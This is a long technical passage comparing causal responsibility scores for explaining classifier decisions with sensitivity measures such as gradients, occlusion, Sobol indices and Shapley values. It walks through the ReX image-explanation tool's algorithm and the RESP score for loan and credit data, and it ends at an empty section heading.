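With a threshold of 2, masking y leaves a score of 3, so the label stays the same. Masking x leaves a score of 1, so the label changes and x has a responsibility of 1. The only possible witness set for y is x, but masking x already changes the label, so y has a responsibility of 0. The gradient of the score with respect to y is still 1 because changing y changes the score, but masking y doesn't change the label.

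With a threshold of 3.5, masking either input changes the label, so each has a responsibility of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, masking one input changes the label only if the other is also masked, so each needs the other as a witness. The gradients are the same in both cases.

Occlusion and Sobol indices also don't depend on the threshold if we apply them to the score. At every threshold, occlusion gives 3 and 1, and the first-order Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If we apply them to the label, their values do change with the threshold. The choice of output can matter as much as the choice of method, so people who compare explanation tools should first check which output each one explains.

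### What each measure leaves out

The same example shows that responsibility ignores the size of the change needed. With a threshold of 3.5, x and y both have responsibility 1, but x has to fall by only a sixth to change the label, while y has to fall by a half. The gradients, 3 and 1, reflect that difference exactly. Yaacov and colleagues criticize ordinary responsibility for treating small and large changes alike, and they propose a version that weights each change by its distance from the original.

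Responsibility also jumps at the decision boundary. If the threshold moves from 2.99 to 3.01, the responsibility of y goes from 0 to 1, although the model has hardly changed. If masking one image patch lowers a classifier's confidence from 95 per cent to 55 per cent but the label stays the same, that drop alone gives the patch no responsibility. If masking another patch lowers confidence from 51 to 49 per cent in a two-way choice, the label changes and that patch has a responsibility of 1. A doctor who reads the classifier's confidence as a measure of risk would probably want to know about the first patch too.

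One-at-a-time sensitivity measures can miss redundant causes, as the toy picture shows. Measures that average over many mutants usually find these causes, but positive and negative effects can cancel out. Suppose a model gives the label when two parts, P and Q, are both visible or both masked. In the full picture, masking either part loses the label, so each has a responsibility of 1. But if we start from a blank picture and reveal the parts one by one, revealing the first loses the label and revealing the second restores it. Each part comes first half the time, so both Shapley values are 0. Both first-order Sobol indices are also 0, since the label appears half the time whether P is visible or not, and the same is true of Q. Only the total Sobol indices, which are both 1, show the effect.

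Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe the same difficulty for formulas with "exclusive or", where an input of True can raise or lower the output depending on the other input. They add that estimates of Shapley values then depend heavily on which combinations a tool samples. They also trained networks to perfect accuracy on such formulas, but note that the gradient is still a doubtful guide. The formula itself has no slope, so the slope the network learns between valid inputs may be an artefact of training.

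### Whether responsibility is just sensitivity analysis of the label

In a two-layer model, responsibility is largely just sensitivity analysis in which the output is the label and we change combinations of parts instead of one part at a time. We can compute every score in the table except the gradient from the labels of the sixteen mutants alone. Responsibility is also not the only measure based on interventions, since masking a part to compute a Sobol index or a Shapley value is the same intervention as masking it to search for a witness set.

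Responsibility and occlusion both give a part of a picture a score of 1 when its smallest witness set is empty, because occluding that part alone changes the label. If every part either changes the label when occluded alone or is not a cause at all, computing responsibility adds nothing to occlusion.

Responsibility and sensitivity analysis differ once the witness set has at least one member. A naive extension of occlusion would find the smallest set of parts that contains a given part and removes the label when masked, then score the part as 1 divided by the set's size. For A, B and C, this gives the correct 1/2. But D would score 1/3, because masking A, C and D together removes the label. The definition of a cause excludes D because masking A and C alone removes the label. A sensitivity analyst could add the same rule, but that would mean adopting the definition of a cause.

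A bigger difference is that the total Sobol index uses an average, while responsibility uses a minimum. The index depends on how many settings of the other parts make a given part critical, and responsibility depends on how far the actual picture is from the nearest such setting. C is critical in three times as many settings as A, but both have the same responsibility because the nearest setting is one change away for each.

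Measures that average over all settings also don't depend on which picture the model actually labelled. In the earlier examples, where ten parts are all necessary for a label or each enough for it, each part is critical in just one of the 512 settings of the others. In both cases, each part therefore has a first-order Sobol index of about 0.001, a total index of about 0.5 and a Shapley value of 1/10. Of these measures, only responsibility differs, at 1 in the first case and 1/10 in the second, because removing one part from the full picture destroys the label in the first case but not in the second. In the smaller example, the thresholds of 3.5 and 0.5 also give identical Shapley values but different responsibilities.

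If we broadened the term "sensitivity analysis" to include the minimum distance from the actual input to a change of label, responsibility would be one of its methods. Sobol indices would still not distinguish a necessary part from a redundant one.

The sceptic's argument also applies only to two-layer models. If inputs affect one another, as lightning and a match affect a fire through intermediate events, a causal model contains equations that a list of inputs and outputs does not.

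### The axioms behind the score

We can also compare measures by listing the properties we want and checking which scores have them. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) does this for three scores, all computed from the minimal sets of features whose change alters the outcome. In the earlier toy picture, these sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the feature. The Holler–Packel index, from the study of voting power, is the number of sets that contain it. The Deegan–Packel index also counts those sets, but weights a set of k members by 1/k. (The 2021 paper divides both voting indices by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which does not affect the ranking within one picture.) A, B and C score 1, 1 and 2 on the Holler–Packel index, and 1/2, 1/2 and 1 on the Deegan–Packel index. Both voting indices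 therefore break the tie in favour of C, because it belongs to two sets.

All three indices have two basic properties. Under symmetry, renaming or reordering the features does not affect their scores. Under the null feature axiom, a feature in none of the sets scores 0. Biradar and colleagues prove that responsibility is the only index that also satisfies three further axioms:

- Minimum size monotonicity: the smaller the smallest set that contains a feature, the higher its score, and features whose smallest sets are equally large score the same.
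- Unit efficiency: a feature that changes the outcome by itself, and belongs to no other minimal set, scores 1.
- Contraction: if we merge several features into one, the merged feature scores no more than their separate scores added together. It scores exactly that sum if the merged features are a smallest set for each of them.

Contraction is the least obvious of these axioms. In the toy picture, merging A and C creates a single block. Masking that block removes the label, so its responsibility is 1, which equals the sum of the separate responsibilities, 1/2 + 1/2. The block also scores 1 on the Deegan–Packel index, but the separate scores add up to 3/2, so that index violates the axiom. The Holler–Packel index also violates it, because the block scores 1 and the separate scores add up to 3.

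Both voting indices also violate minimum size monotonicity. The 2021 paper compares a feature that can change the outcome by itself with one that can't, but that appears in three sets of two features. The Deegan–Packel index is 1 for the first feature and 3/2 for the second, and the Holler–Packel index is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Responsibility is 1 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

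In exchange, the voting indices have properties that responsibility lacks:

| Property | Responsibility | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller smallest set never means a lower score | yes | no | no |
| Belonging to more sets never means a lower score, whatever their sizes | no | yes | no |
| Shrinking any of a feature's sets raises its score | no | no | yes |
| The number and sizes of the sets fix the total of all scores | no | yes | yes |

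In the proofs, the fixed totals distinguish the voting indices from other measures. The Holler–Packel scores add up to the combined size of all the sets, and the Deegan–Packel scores add up to the number of sets. Both indices also satisfy an axiom that Biradar and colleagues call minimal monotonicity, which requires that a feature's score never fall when the feature joins more sets and keeps those it had. Responsibility satisfies this axiom too, since adding sets to a feature's list cannot make its smallest set larger. But a feature's responsibility need not rise when it joins more sets, which is why the measure produces ties.

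Shapley values add up to 1 here, but none of the three indices always does. Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can always add up to 1 while satisfying symmetry, the null feature axiom and minimal monotonicity. To see why, suppose that a label depends only on C. The only minimal set is {C}, so C must score 1. Now suppose that the label needs both C and another part, E. The minimal sets are {C} and {E}. C belongs to the same set as before, so it must still score 1. By the same argument, E must also score 1, which makes the total 2. Shapley values keep the total at 1 by cutting C's score to 1/2, even though losing C alone still changes the label. Any method that divides one unit of credit among the parts has to make such cuts.

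Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) prove matching results for minimal sets of features that guarantee the outcome in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*. These sets are a strict form of sufficient explanation, since the outcome must hold for every possible value of the other features, not just when they are masked. In the toy picture the two notions coincide, and the sets are {C} and {A, B}. For these sets, the responsibility index equals sufficient responsibility, so C comes first. The Holler–Packel index gives 1 to all three features, because each belongs to one set. It therefore separates C from A and B when we look for ways to remove the label but ties them when we look for ways to produce it, while the responsibility index does the opposite. The Deegan–Packel index gives C twice as much as A in both cases.

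The 2021 paper also shows that features with equal responsibility can have different Shapley values. In its example, a set of rules rejects a loan applicant. The minimal sets of features that could reverse the decision are age and purpose; age and credit score; age and bank balance; and credit score and bank balance. All four features have a responsibility of 0.5. Age belongs to three of the four sets and has a Shapley value of 0.417, compared with 0.25 each for credit score and bank balance and 0.083 for purpose.

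Biradar and colleagues then delete two of the rules, leaving only two sets, one of age and purpose and the other of age and credit score. Age loses one of its three sets, and its scores on both voting indices fall by a third. Its Shapley value rises to 0.666, because fewer features now share the credit, and its responsibility stays at 0.5. They don't argue for any one index, but they suggest that the indices that fell are better for comparing two models. That seems right for comparing how many ways of reversing the decision involve the applicant's age. But an applicant may want to know how many other features would have to change along with age, and that number is one both before and after the deletion.

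## Approximating responsibility for the pixels of an image

A photograph has too many pixels for an exact search. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) instead score a few large blocks of pixels, drop the ones that don't matter, and cut the others into smaller blocks. They built the method into ReX, an open-source tool from King's College London that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. According to ReX's *Background information* page, the tool began in 2020 as DeepCover, which ranked pixels with a technique for locating bugs in software. DC-Causal, the 2021 version, added causality to the ranking, and ReX followed it.

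### The procedure

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangular blocks.
2. For every combination of blocks, make a mutant that shows those blocks and masks the rest, and run the model on it. There are 15 combinations, leaving out the blank picture. Only 14 are new, because the fifteenth is the picture itself.
3. Use the labels to score each block.
4. Take a block, or a combination of blocks, that keeps the label. Cut it into four smaller blocks and repeat steps 2 and 3, with everything else masked.
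5. Stop cutting when a block has fewer than 10 pixels, or when all four blocks have the same score.
6. Divide each final block's score evenly among its pixels.
7. Start again from a new random cut. After 20 such iterations, average each pixel's scores and rank the pixels.
8. Starting from a blank picture, reveal pixels from the top of the ranking until the model gives the original label.

Suppose the first cut produces the four-part picture from earlier, with A, B, C and D as equal blocks. Nine of the 14 new mutants keep the label "bus". By default, ReX follows only the one that shows the least of the picture, here the mutant with C alone. It cuts C into four, leaves A, B and D masked, and tests 14 more mutants. If the label depends on a tyre in one corner of C, the block with that corner is enough by itself to keep the label, and ReX cuts that block next.

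With even cuts, the blocks of a 224 by 224 picture shrink from 12,544 pixels to 3,136, then 784, 196, 49, 12 and 3. The seventh cut takes them below 10 pixels, so an iteration that follows one block down to that size needs about 98 runs of the model.

When two blocks, A and B, give the label only together, ReX leaves B visible while it cuts A, then leaves A visible while it cuts B. If it masked B while cutting A, no piece of A would bring the label back. The block that stays whole gets no extra responsibility while ReX cuts the other. The programming reference for ReX's *mutant* module lists "static" and "active" boxes separately, which fits this description.

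Keeping one block whole also introduces an error. A small piece of A may be enough with all of B, and a small piece of B may be enough with all of A, but the two small pieces may not be enough together. In step 8, ReX keeps revealing pixels until the model returns the label, so the final set of pixels always produces the label. That set may still be larger than necessary.

### From block scores to an explanation

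Step 6 gives small blocks much more weight per pixel than large ones. With a score of 1, a block of 10 pixels adds 0.1 to each pixel, while a quarter of the picture adds about 0.00008. An iteration that reaches blocks this small therefore adds over a thousand times as much per pixel as one that stops at the first cut. This improves the ranking, since the deeper iteration has located the evidence more closely. But the resulting values only rank the pixels and are no longer degrees of responsibility. A value of 0.1 on the map does not mean that the pixel has a sufficient explanation of ten pixels or a witness set of nine.

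The result of a single iteration depends heavily on where the first cut falls. Chockler and colleagues show how the map changes with more iterations for the photograph of the bus with a person in front of it. After one iteration, the map indicates the right areas only crudely. After ten, it has two separate peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100, the peak at the rear tyre dominates, but the other remains.

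The pseudocode for step 8 reveals one pixel at a time, whereas the tool reveals ten by default. An explanation of 1,500 to 2,500 pixels therefore takes 150 to 250 runs of the model instead of one run per pixel, but the last batch can include up to nine surplus pixels. A larger source of surplus is that ReX never removes a pixel once it is revealed, even if pixels revealed later make it unnecessary. A second pass could try masking each pixel of the explanation in turn, but that would again require one run per pixel.

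### The number of model runs

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of times the procedure runs the model grows at most in proportion to 2ˢnN, where s is the number of blocks per cut, n is the number of pixels, and N is the number of iterations. The factor 2ˢ is the number of combinations of visible and masked blocks in each cut, which is 16 when s = 4. The factor n is included because, in the worst case, ReX keeps cutting until every block is a single pixel.

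Repeatedly cutting an image of n pixels into four parts until only single pixels remain takes about n/3 cuts. A 224 by 224 image takes 16,725 cuts. At 14 runs per cut and 20 iterations, the total is about 4.7 million runs, which is a lot for one image but a tiny fraction of the number of its mutants.

Real runs take far less computation. The ReX tutorial uses ten iterations to explain why ResNet50 labels a photograph as a ladybird. According to the printed statistics, 343 mutants kept the label and 763 lost it. The total of 1,106 equals 79 × 14, which suggests 79 cuts of 14 mutants each, or about eight cuts per iteration. The deepest search went down seven levels.

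Following only one mutant after each cut reduces the number of runs. That number then grows with the number of levels, and doubling the width and height of an image adds only one level.

Without that restriction, the published bound seems too low. The proof counts one cut per block, but the pseudocode loops over combinations of blocks, and one block can belong to several combinations that keep the label. In the four-part picture, A is visible in five of the nine new mutants that keep the label. Following all nine would cut A five times, and the repetition would multiply at every level below. ReX's developers caution on its *Configuration* page that keeping every mutant may slow the tool down significantly.

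### A mismatch between the definition and the algorithm

The 2026 paper defines a block's score as its sufficient responsibility, which depends on how few blocks must be *visible* to produce the label. The pseudocode instead finds the smallest number k of *masked* blocks in any mutant that shows the block and keeps the label, and returns 1/(k+1).

The text around the pseudocode requires that masking the block in that mutant change the label, but the pseudocode omits this condition. With the condition, k is the size of the smallest witness set in the four-part picture, and the algorithm returns ordinary responsibility. Without it, the result depends on whether the unmasked picture counts as a mutant.

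| Reading | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (sufficient responsibility) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithm with the condition from the text | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Algorithm as printed, unmasked picture included | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm as printed, unmasked picture excluded | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The printed algorithm cannot be what its designers intended. If the unmasked picture counts, k is 0 for every block of every picture, so all four blocks tie and the search stops at the first cut. If it doesn't count, the four blocks of the toy picture still tie, so D gets as much responsibility as C.

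Adding the condition corrects the score of D, but the algorithm still doesn't give the score in the definition. Chockler and colleagues write that a block has responsibility 1 if it alone is required for the label, and that two blocks required together have 0.5 each. Both numbers follow from the definition, but the algorithm gives each of the two blocks 1, because masking either one loses the label. It gives them 0.5 only if we exclude the unmasked picture, and then the single required block also gets 0.5. Chockler and colleagues are also inconsistent about how exact the block scores are, calling their computation precise in one place and an approximation of sufficient responsibility in another.

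An earlier draft of the paper used ordinary responsibility with the same pseudocode, so the mismatch probably arose when the definition was changed and the algorithm was not. A small repair would be to keep the condition and let k be the smallest number of *other visible* blocks. C then scores 1, A and B score 1/2, and D scores 0. The repaired version matches the definition for any model in which revealing a block never loses the label.

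The documentation suggests that ReX follows the definition. The reference page for its *resp_maps* module lists a responsibility function that takes a single mutant as its input, and the settings page refers to the responsibility of "a passing mutation", meaning a mutant that keeps the label. A score for a single mutant could well be 1 divided by the number of blocks it shows. A witness set fits less easily, because checking one means comparing two mutants. But the reference gives no formula, so finding out exactly what the tool computes requires reading the source code.

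The same page describes updating the maps with all the mutants that keep the label. If that means every visible block gets credit, without a check that the mutant shows only the blocks needed to keep the label, D would get some too. If each visible block gets 1 divided by the number of visible blocks in its mutant, the totals over the nine mutants are 3.5 for C, 2 each for A and B, and 1.5 for D. The blocks would still be in the right order, but D would score above 0 despite having no effect.

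The mismatch has limited effect under the default settings. Ordinary and sufficient responsibility assign 0 to the same blocks, at least when revealing a block never loses the label. ReX also chooses the next mutant by its visible area, not by the scores of its blocks. The choice of score can still affect when the search stops. Suppose that the label requires either C alone or A, B and D together. All four blocks then have an ordinary responsibility of 1/2, so the search ends without looking inside C. With sufficient responsibility, C scores 1 and the other blocks score 1/3 each, so the search continues.

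### When responsible pixels are in the wrong block

ReX can ignore most of the image only because it assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible blocks. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a responsible pixel is surrounded by pixels with very low responsibility, especially in adversarial images, which are altered to fool a model. They report that they don't encounter the problem in practice, and attribute this to the strong correlations between pixels in real images.

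The assumption can also fail because a block's responsibility depends on how many blocks are needed to produce the label, regardless of how many pixels are needed within them. Suppose blocks A and B contain one decisive pixel each, and these two pixels together produce the label. Block C produces it alone, but only with 500 of its pixels visible. The two pixels in A and B then have a sufficient responsibility of 1/2 each, and the 500 pixels in C have 1/500 each. But as blocks, C scores 1, while A and B score 1/2 each. If the blocks are of equal size, ReX continues with C and drops the two most responsible pixels in the image.

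Photographs rarely contain single decisive pixels like this, so the correlation argument is reasonable here. It is weaker when explanations overlap, as they do in the bus photograph. If a cut leaves the whole rear tyre in one block, that block alone is enough for the classification. The front tyre is enough only when combined with part of the rear tyre, so its block gets a responsibility of 0. ReX can credit the front tyre only in iterations whose cuts happen to divide the rear tyre.

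The lack of failures in practice is also limited evidence, because ReX doesn't search the blocks it drops, so it wouldn't show what it missed there. A stronger test would use models whose decisive pixels we know in advance.

A different problem arises when the cut runs through an object in the middle of the picture. If the label depends on a piece from every block, all four blocks get the same score. According to the text of the 2026 paper, ReX then starts again from another cut. In the pseudocode, the iteration ends and returns the tied scores. Both versions continue with a new cut, but in the pseudocode the tie uses up one of the 20 iterations.

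How often this happens depends on the size of the object. Suppose each cut consists of one vertical and one horizontal line, placed at random and independently. If the necessary region spans a third of the picture's width and a third of its height, both lines cross it in one cut out of nine, so a run loses about two iterations. If the region spans nine tenths of each, both lines cross it in 81 per cent of cuts, and most iterations stop before locating anything. These iterations do little harm to the ranking, because they give each pixel of a large block a very small score, but they leave few others to locate the region.

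Four blocks can also tie in responsibility because each is enough on its own to produce the classification, as when the same texture fills the whole image. ReX stops in this case too, although splitting any of the blocks further would give a smaller explanation.

Chockler and colleagues write that if no further subdivision of a block gives the label, all four of its pieces score 0 and the search ends. By their definition, each piece should score 1/4, because all four together are enough to give the label. If the zeros went into the map, they would erase the score of a block that ReX had just found to matter.

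### Choosing the settings

ReX's developers recommend a masking value of 0 for images. This is often not black, because ReX applies the mask after normalisation, which shifts and rescales the colours to the range the model expects. In the tutorial, normalisation subtracts the average colour of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so 0 stands for that average, a brownish grey. It is a sensible default because it is neither very bright nor very dark. However, the tool's "raw" output can mislead users because it draws the masked regions in black, which is not the colour that such a model received.

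An empty explanation means that the masking value alone produces the label, which the user can confirm by running the model once on an image filled with that value. A less obvious problem arises when the masking colour is partial evidence for the label, as grey might be for a road. Masking the real evidence then has less effect than it should, and the pixel ranking changes when the user tries another value. ReX also offers the image's minimum and mean as masking values, which makes the comparison easy.

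More iterations generally produce smaller explanations but require proportionally more computation. With too few, the map has straight edges where the cuts fell and varies noticeably between random seeds. When a result seems strange, the tutorial recommends checking the run statistics, because the cause is often a shallow search or a low number of mutants. It suggests increasing the iterations as the easiest remedy. Very large numbers of iterations also have a drawback. In the bus example, the weaker of the two peaks sank as the iterations went on, so a reader of the later map might overlook a second explanation that the model would accept.

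The minimum block size of 10 pixels limits how precisely ReX can locate the evidence. If the minimum is too large, the explanation consists of coarse patches that include background, and if it is too small, ReX needs extra runs to distinguish between specks. By default, step 8 also uses this setting for the number of pixels it reveals at a time, so a larger minimum makes the final explanation coarser too. The minimum applies to the image after resizing. Ten pixels are 0.02 per cent of a 224 by 224 input but only 0.004 per cent of a 512 by 512 one, so a setting that suits one model may be needlessly fine for another.

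The pruning strategy decides which mutants ReX follows after each cut. By default, ReX keeps only the mutant with the smallest visible area, which takes little computation and leads towards small explanations. But this drops every alternative at once. When ReX follows C in the four-part picture, it doesn't cut A or B further for the rest of that iteration. It would follow A and B only if a cut made the two together smaller than C. A second explanation therefore appears on the map largely by chance, depending on where the cuts fall. If a picture has several obvious cues but the map has a single peak, the user can let ReX keep more mutants to see whether other peaks appear. A separate option limits computation by capping the number of combinations per iteration.

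Each cut produces four blocks, and this number is not a user setting. Chockler and colleagues chose four because one call to a random number generator can make the cut, and because the model can usually process all 15 mutants in one batch. Eight blocks would mean 255 combinations, and sixteen would mean 65,535. They argue that more blocks would add little, since repeated cutting produces the finer division anyway. Using four blocks also makes combinations simple to handle, because ReX never has to refine more than three blocks together.

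Three ReX options, all off by default, change the score itself. They weight responsibility by the model's confidence, multiply it by the depth of the search, or subtract the responsibility of mutants that lose the label. Weighting by confidence partly answers the complaint that responsibility ignores everything except the label, and the other two can produce cleaner maps. However, a map made with any of them no longer approximates either degree of responsibility. The developers advise against multiplying by depth when looking for several explanations, because it tends to suppress the weaker ones.

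### Pictures unlike the training images

Most of the mutants in a run are almost blank, which makes them unlike the photographs the model was trained on. In the first cut, each mutant shows one to three of the four blocks. If the cuts are even and ReX follows a single block after each one, every mutant from the third cut on shows less than 6.25 per cent of the image. These mutants come from five of the seven cuts and make up 70 of the 98 mutants in an iteration.

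Chockler and colleagues defend partly covered pictures as valid inputs. They refer to a set of photographs that they covered with patches, and they note that a real object in front of the subject has the same effect. They use this to show that covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged, which is true however strange the picture looks. But it doesn't establish that a model's response to an almost blank picture shows what the model relied on in the full one. A photograph with a patch over part of it is also much closer to the training images than a few specks on a uniform background are.

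In the tutorial, the explanation for the ladybird photograph covers 0.28 per cent of the picture, or 140 pixels. In another run on the same photograph, also with a ResNet50, ReX reports an explanation covering 0.04 per cent, or about 20 pixels. Anyone can check that those pixels produce the label "ladybird", but this may only be because no other available label fits a few coloured specks on grey any better. By default, ReX accepts any mutant with the right label, however low the model's confidence in that label.

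The developers note on the settings page that explanations often have very low confidence. A set of pixels may even produce the label when the model processes it in a batch of 64 pictures but not when the model processes it alone, only because of rounding error. We can learn almost nothing from such an explanation about why the model labelled the original photograph as it did.

Unnatural pictures can also cause errors in the opposite direction. Masks have long straight edges, which may cause the model to output a different label. A block with good evidence for "bus" would then fail the test, and ReX would drop it.

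Users can require more confidence. One setting discards mutants whose confidence is below a chosen fraction of the original's. The model was 48 per cent confident in the ladybird, so a fraction of 0.5 would discard every mutant below 24 per cent. Another setting makes ReX keep revealing pixels until the explanation itself reaches a minimum confidence. Both settings make explanations larger and less likely to be accidents, but they do not make the mutants look more natural.

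Filling the masked areas with parts of real pictures would make them look more natural. Chockler and colleagues' general description of an explanation allows this, since the replacement values can come from a chosen dataset. But the added content can also affect the classification. A piece of road might make "bus" more likely and a piece of sea might make it less likely, so the ranking would depend on which pictures were used.

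A user can check ReX's map more simply by cutting the picture into a few large blocks and computing each block's ordinary responsibility exactly. When the witness sets are small, the mutants that determine responsibility still show most of the picture. In the four-part example, the mutants that establish A, B and C as causes show at least half of it. If ReX's top pixels lie in a block that has responsibility 0, the user has good reason to doubt the map.

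## Computing responsibility for numeric and dependent inputs

A column in a table usually has many possible values, whereas a pixel is either visible or masked. If a bank's model rejects an 18-year-old, we can replace 18 with any other age, and perhaps only some of those ages lead to approval. Columns with many values therefore need a finer responsibility score. Columns can also depend on one another. Someone who loses her income will probably not keep the same savings, so changing only the income column may describe a person who could not exist. Avoiding this may require a causal model of the input itself.

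### Redrawing a feature

We can extend the binary definition to features with many values by calling a feature critical if at least one replacement value changes the label, but this gives some features too much responsibility. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) describes a rejected applicant who would get the loan if he were 25 instead of 18. His age has a responsibility of 1, even if the model would still reject him at every other age. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) uses a similar case to argue for averaging over all replacement values.

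Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, take this average over a population. Let L be 1 if the model rejects an applicant and 0 if it approves. Their COUNTER score for feature i of applicant x is

COUNTER(x, i) = L(x) − E[L(x with feature i redrawn)].

We redraw a feature by replacing its value with a random one from the population and leaving the other features unchanged. For a rejected applicant, the feature's score is the probability that the redraw reverses the decision.

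Bertossi and colleagues show why the population matters with an example in which a US bank rejects a woman's loan application. Among millions of past customers, a clerk finds one from Luxembourg who otherwise matched her and got the loan. Her place of origin is therefore critical, but it is a poor explanation. She would still have been rejected with almost any other place of origin, so its COUNTER score is close to 0.

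COUNTER is still a but-for test, so it gives every feature 0 when no single change reverses the decision. The RESP score solves this by first changing a witness set W to new values that leave the applicant rejected:

RESP(x, i) = (1 − E[L(x with W changed and feature i redrawn)]) / (1 + |W|),

where |W| is the number of features in W. We use the smallest W that makes the score more than 0, and the highest score if several changes of that size work. If W is empty, RESP equals COUNTER.

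Suppose a bank rejects a woman who has applied for credit three times in the past week, lives in district 1, and has neither a guarantor nor a permanent job. It would approve her if she had applied fewer times, or lived in district 10, or had both a guarantor and a permanent job. For each input, all values are equally common.

| Feature | Her value | Possible values | Responsibility | COUNTER | RESP |
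|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| District | 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Guarantor | no | yes, no | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Permanent job | no | yes, no | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Three of the four possible numbers of applications bring approval, but only one of the ten districts does. Changing the guarantor alone makes no difference. If we first give the applicant a permanent job, the bank still rejects her, but randomly redrawing the guarantor value then brings approval half the time. The guarantor's RESP score is therefore 1/2 divided by 1 + 1, or 1/4. Ordinary responsibility ranks her district above the guarantor because moving to district 10 would be enough for approval, but RESP ranks it lower because no other district would help her.

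In an example from *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2020) gives one on/off feature a score of 1/2, with another feature as its witness set. But he also notes that changing the other feature alone reverses the label, so it can't be a witness set under his own definition.

### Side effects of the definition

Because a redraw can return the original value, an on/off part that is visible half the time has a RESP score equal to half its ordinary responsibility. In the four-part picture, A, B and C each score 1/4 and D scores 0. If the two values are not equally common, the ranking can also change. For example, a critical feature scores only 0.01 if 1 per cent of the population has the other value.

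RESP can also fall when a feature gains influence. Suppose one person in a thousand has a bank director as guarantor, and this alone is enough for approval. The guarantor column now has a COUNTER score of 0.001, so the search stops at the empty witness set and RESP drops from about 1/4 to 0.001. Taking the highest score over witness sets of every size would avoid this, but the score would no longer depend on the smallest witness set.

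Finally, the definition requires only that the decision stay the same when all of W is changed, and does not check subsets of W. Without that check, A's loading wrongly counts as a cause in Halpern's prisoner example, where A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. If each action has probability 1/2, A's loading gets a RESP score of 1/6, although Halpern thinks it should be 0.

### Between responsibility and sensitivity analysis

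Variance-based sensitivity analysis also redraws inputs and averages the results. The total Sobol index does this at every setting of the other inputs and measures the variance, whereas COUNTER does it only at the actual setting and measures the fall in the average label. COUNTER is also related to SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Bertossi and colleagues prove that, with n features, the part of a feature's SHAP score that comes from adding it last is its COUNTER score divided by n.

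Bertossi describes another score, the causal effect, which goes further in this direction by dropping the witness set and averaging over every state of the other parts. His example is a network with three separate routes between two points, of one, two and three links. Each of the six links has a responsibility of 1/3, because we must break both of the other routes before it becomes critical. He finds this counterintuitive, since one link connects the two points directly. The causal effect is 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link of the two-link route and 0.09 for each link of the longest. In the four-part picture, the causal effect of each part equals the share of settings in which that part is critical, which also determines the Sobol and RISE rankings.

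RESP averages over the values of the feature it scores, as sensitivity analysis does, but it still depends on the smallest change to the other features, as causal responsibility does. Its score therefore depends on the actual applicant, unlike an average over all settings.

### An early comparison with SHAP

Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP with SHAP in 2020 on data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. They trained a model to predict late payment and explained its decisions for the 1,020 test applicants it classified as high risk. They also ranked the features with another team's method, which uses the model's internal weights. RESP and this method both ranked the time since the last credit inquiry first most often, while SHAP never ranked it first.

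They also compared the top four features that each pair of methods gave for each applicant, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. The average was 0.276 for RESP and the internal method, 0.213 for SHAP and the internal method, and 0.263 for RESP and SHAP. RESP therefore agreed slightly more with the internal method on this measure, but SHAP shared at least one feature with the internal method for more applicants (88.5 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for RESP). RESP gave no explanation for 101 applicants, because the experiment allowed witness sets of at most one feature.

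The internal method's rankings can't be treated as ground truth either. For one applicant, raising an external risk estimate from 61 to 81 reversed the decision. The internal method ranked two other features above that estimate, although changing either of them did not reverse the decision.

Bertossi and colleagues computed the two scores on different populations, which is a deeper problem for the comparison. RESP needs applicants who differ in only one feature, and real datasets contain almost none. With 10,000 rows and 30 features of ten values each, the formula in the paper gives a random applicant at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a non-zero score with up to eight witnesses. The paper prints a figure ten times smaller, apparently by mistake. They therefore computed RESP on an artificial population in which every column varies independently. Computing SHAP exactly on that population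 can be as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so they used the real rows for SHAP. They suspect that this choice explains why SHAP gave little or no weight to the time since the last inquiry. The results are of historical interest, but they don't show which score is better.

In a second experiment, on card fraud, Bertossi and colleagues cut each numeric column into bands and represented each band by its average. The features that RESP most often ranked first stayed much the same between 10 and 500 bands, but the computation time for 846 transactions rose from under 4 minutes to about 11 hours. Bands make a continuous column manageable, but a move to the next band still counts the same as a move to the far end of the range.

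### Counting how far a value must move

Yaacov and colleagues measure the move directly, in their study of simulated cars that crash into obstacles. Each obstacle has a position on the track, and an intervention can shift it or remove it. The user chooses a function d that measures how far the changed scene is from the original. A set of variables is a distance-weighted cause if changing them prevents the crash and no subset of them can prevent it with a smaller move. The distance-weighted responsibility of a variable is

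1 / (1 + d),

where d is the distance to the closest scene produced by a cause that contains the variable. If no cause contains it, the score is 0.

We can try this on the earlier model, which outputs the label 1 if 3x + y exceeds 3.5, at the input x = 1, y = 1. Ordinary responsibility gives x and y the same score, although x has to fall by only 1/6 to change the label and y has to fall by 1/2. If d is the sum of the changes, x scores 6/7 and y scores 2/3, so x now ranks above y, as it did with the gradient.

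Responsibility scores depend on the choice of distance. If d is straight-line distance, the smallest change that loses the label lowers x by 0.15 and y by 0.05, a distance of about 0.158. Changing either variable alone can't lose the label with a smaller move, so x and y together form a cause, and both score 0.86. The same tie arises whenever the nearest point at which the label changes differs from the actual input in every variable. Using the sum of the changes as the distance avoids the tie in this example.

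Units also matter when variables are measured on different scales. Obstacle positions share a scale, but the variables in a loan application do not, so somebody has to decide how many pounds of income equal a year of age. Yaacov and colleagues present ordinary responsibility as the special case in which d counts the changed variables. This is not quite right, because a critical variable would then score 1/2 instead of 1. The ranking of the variables is still the same.

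### The driving experiments

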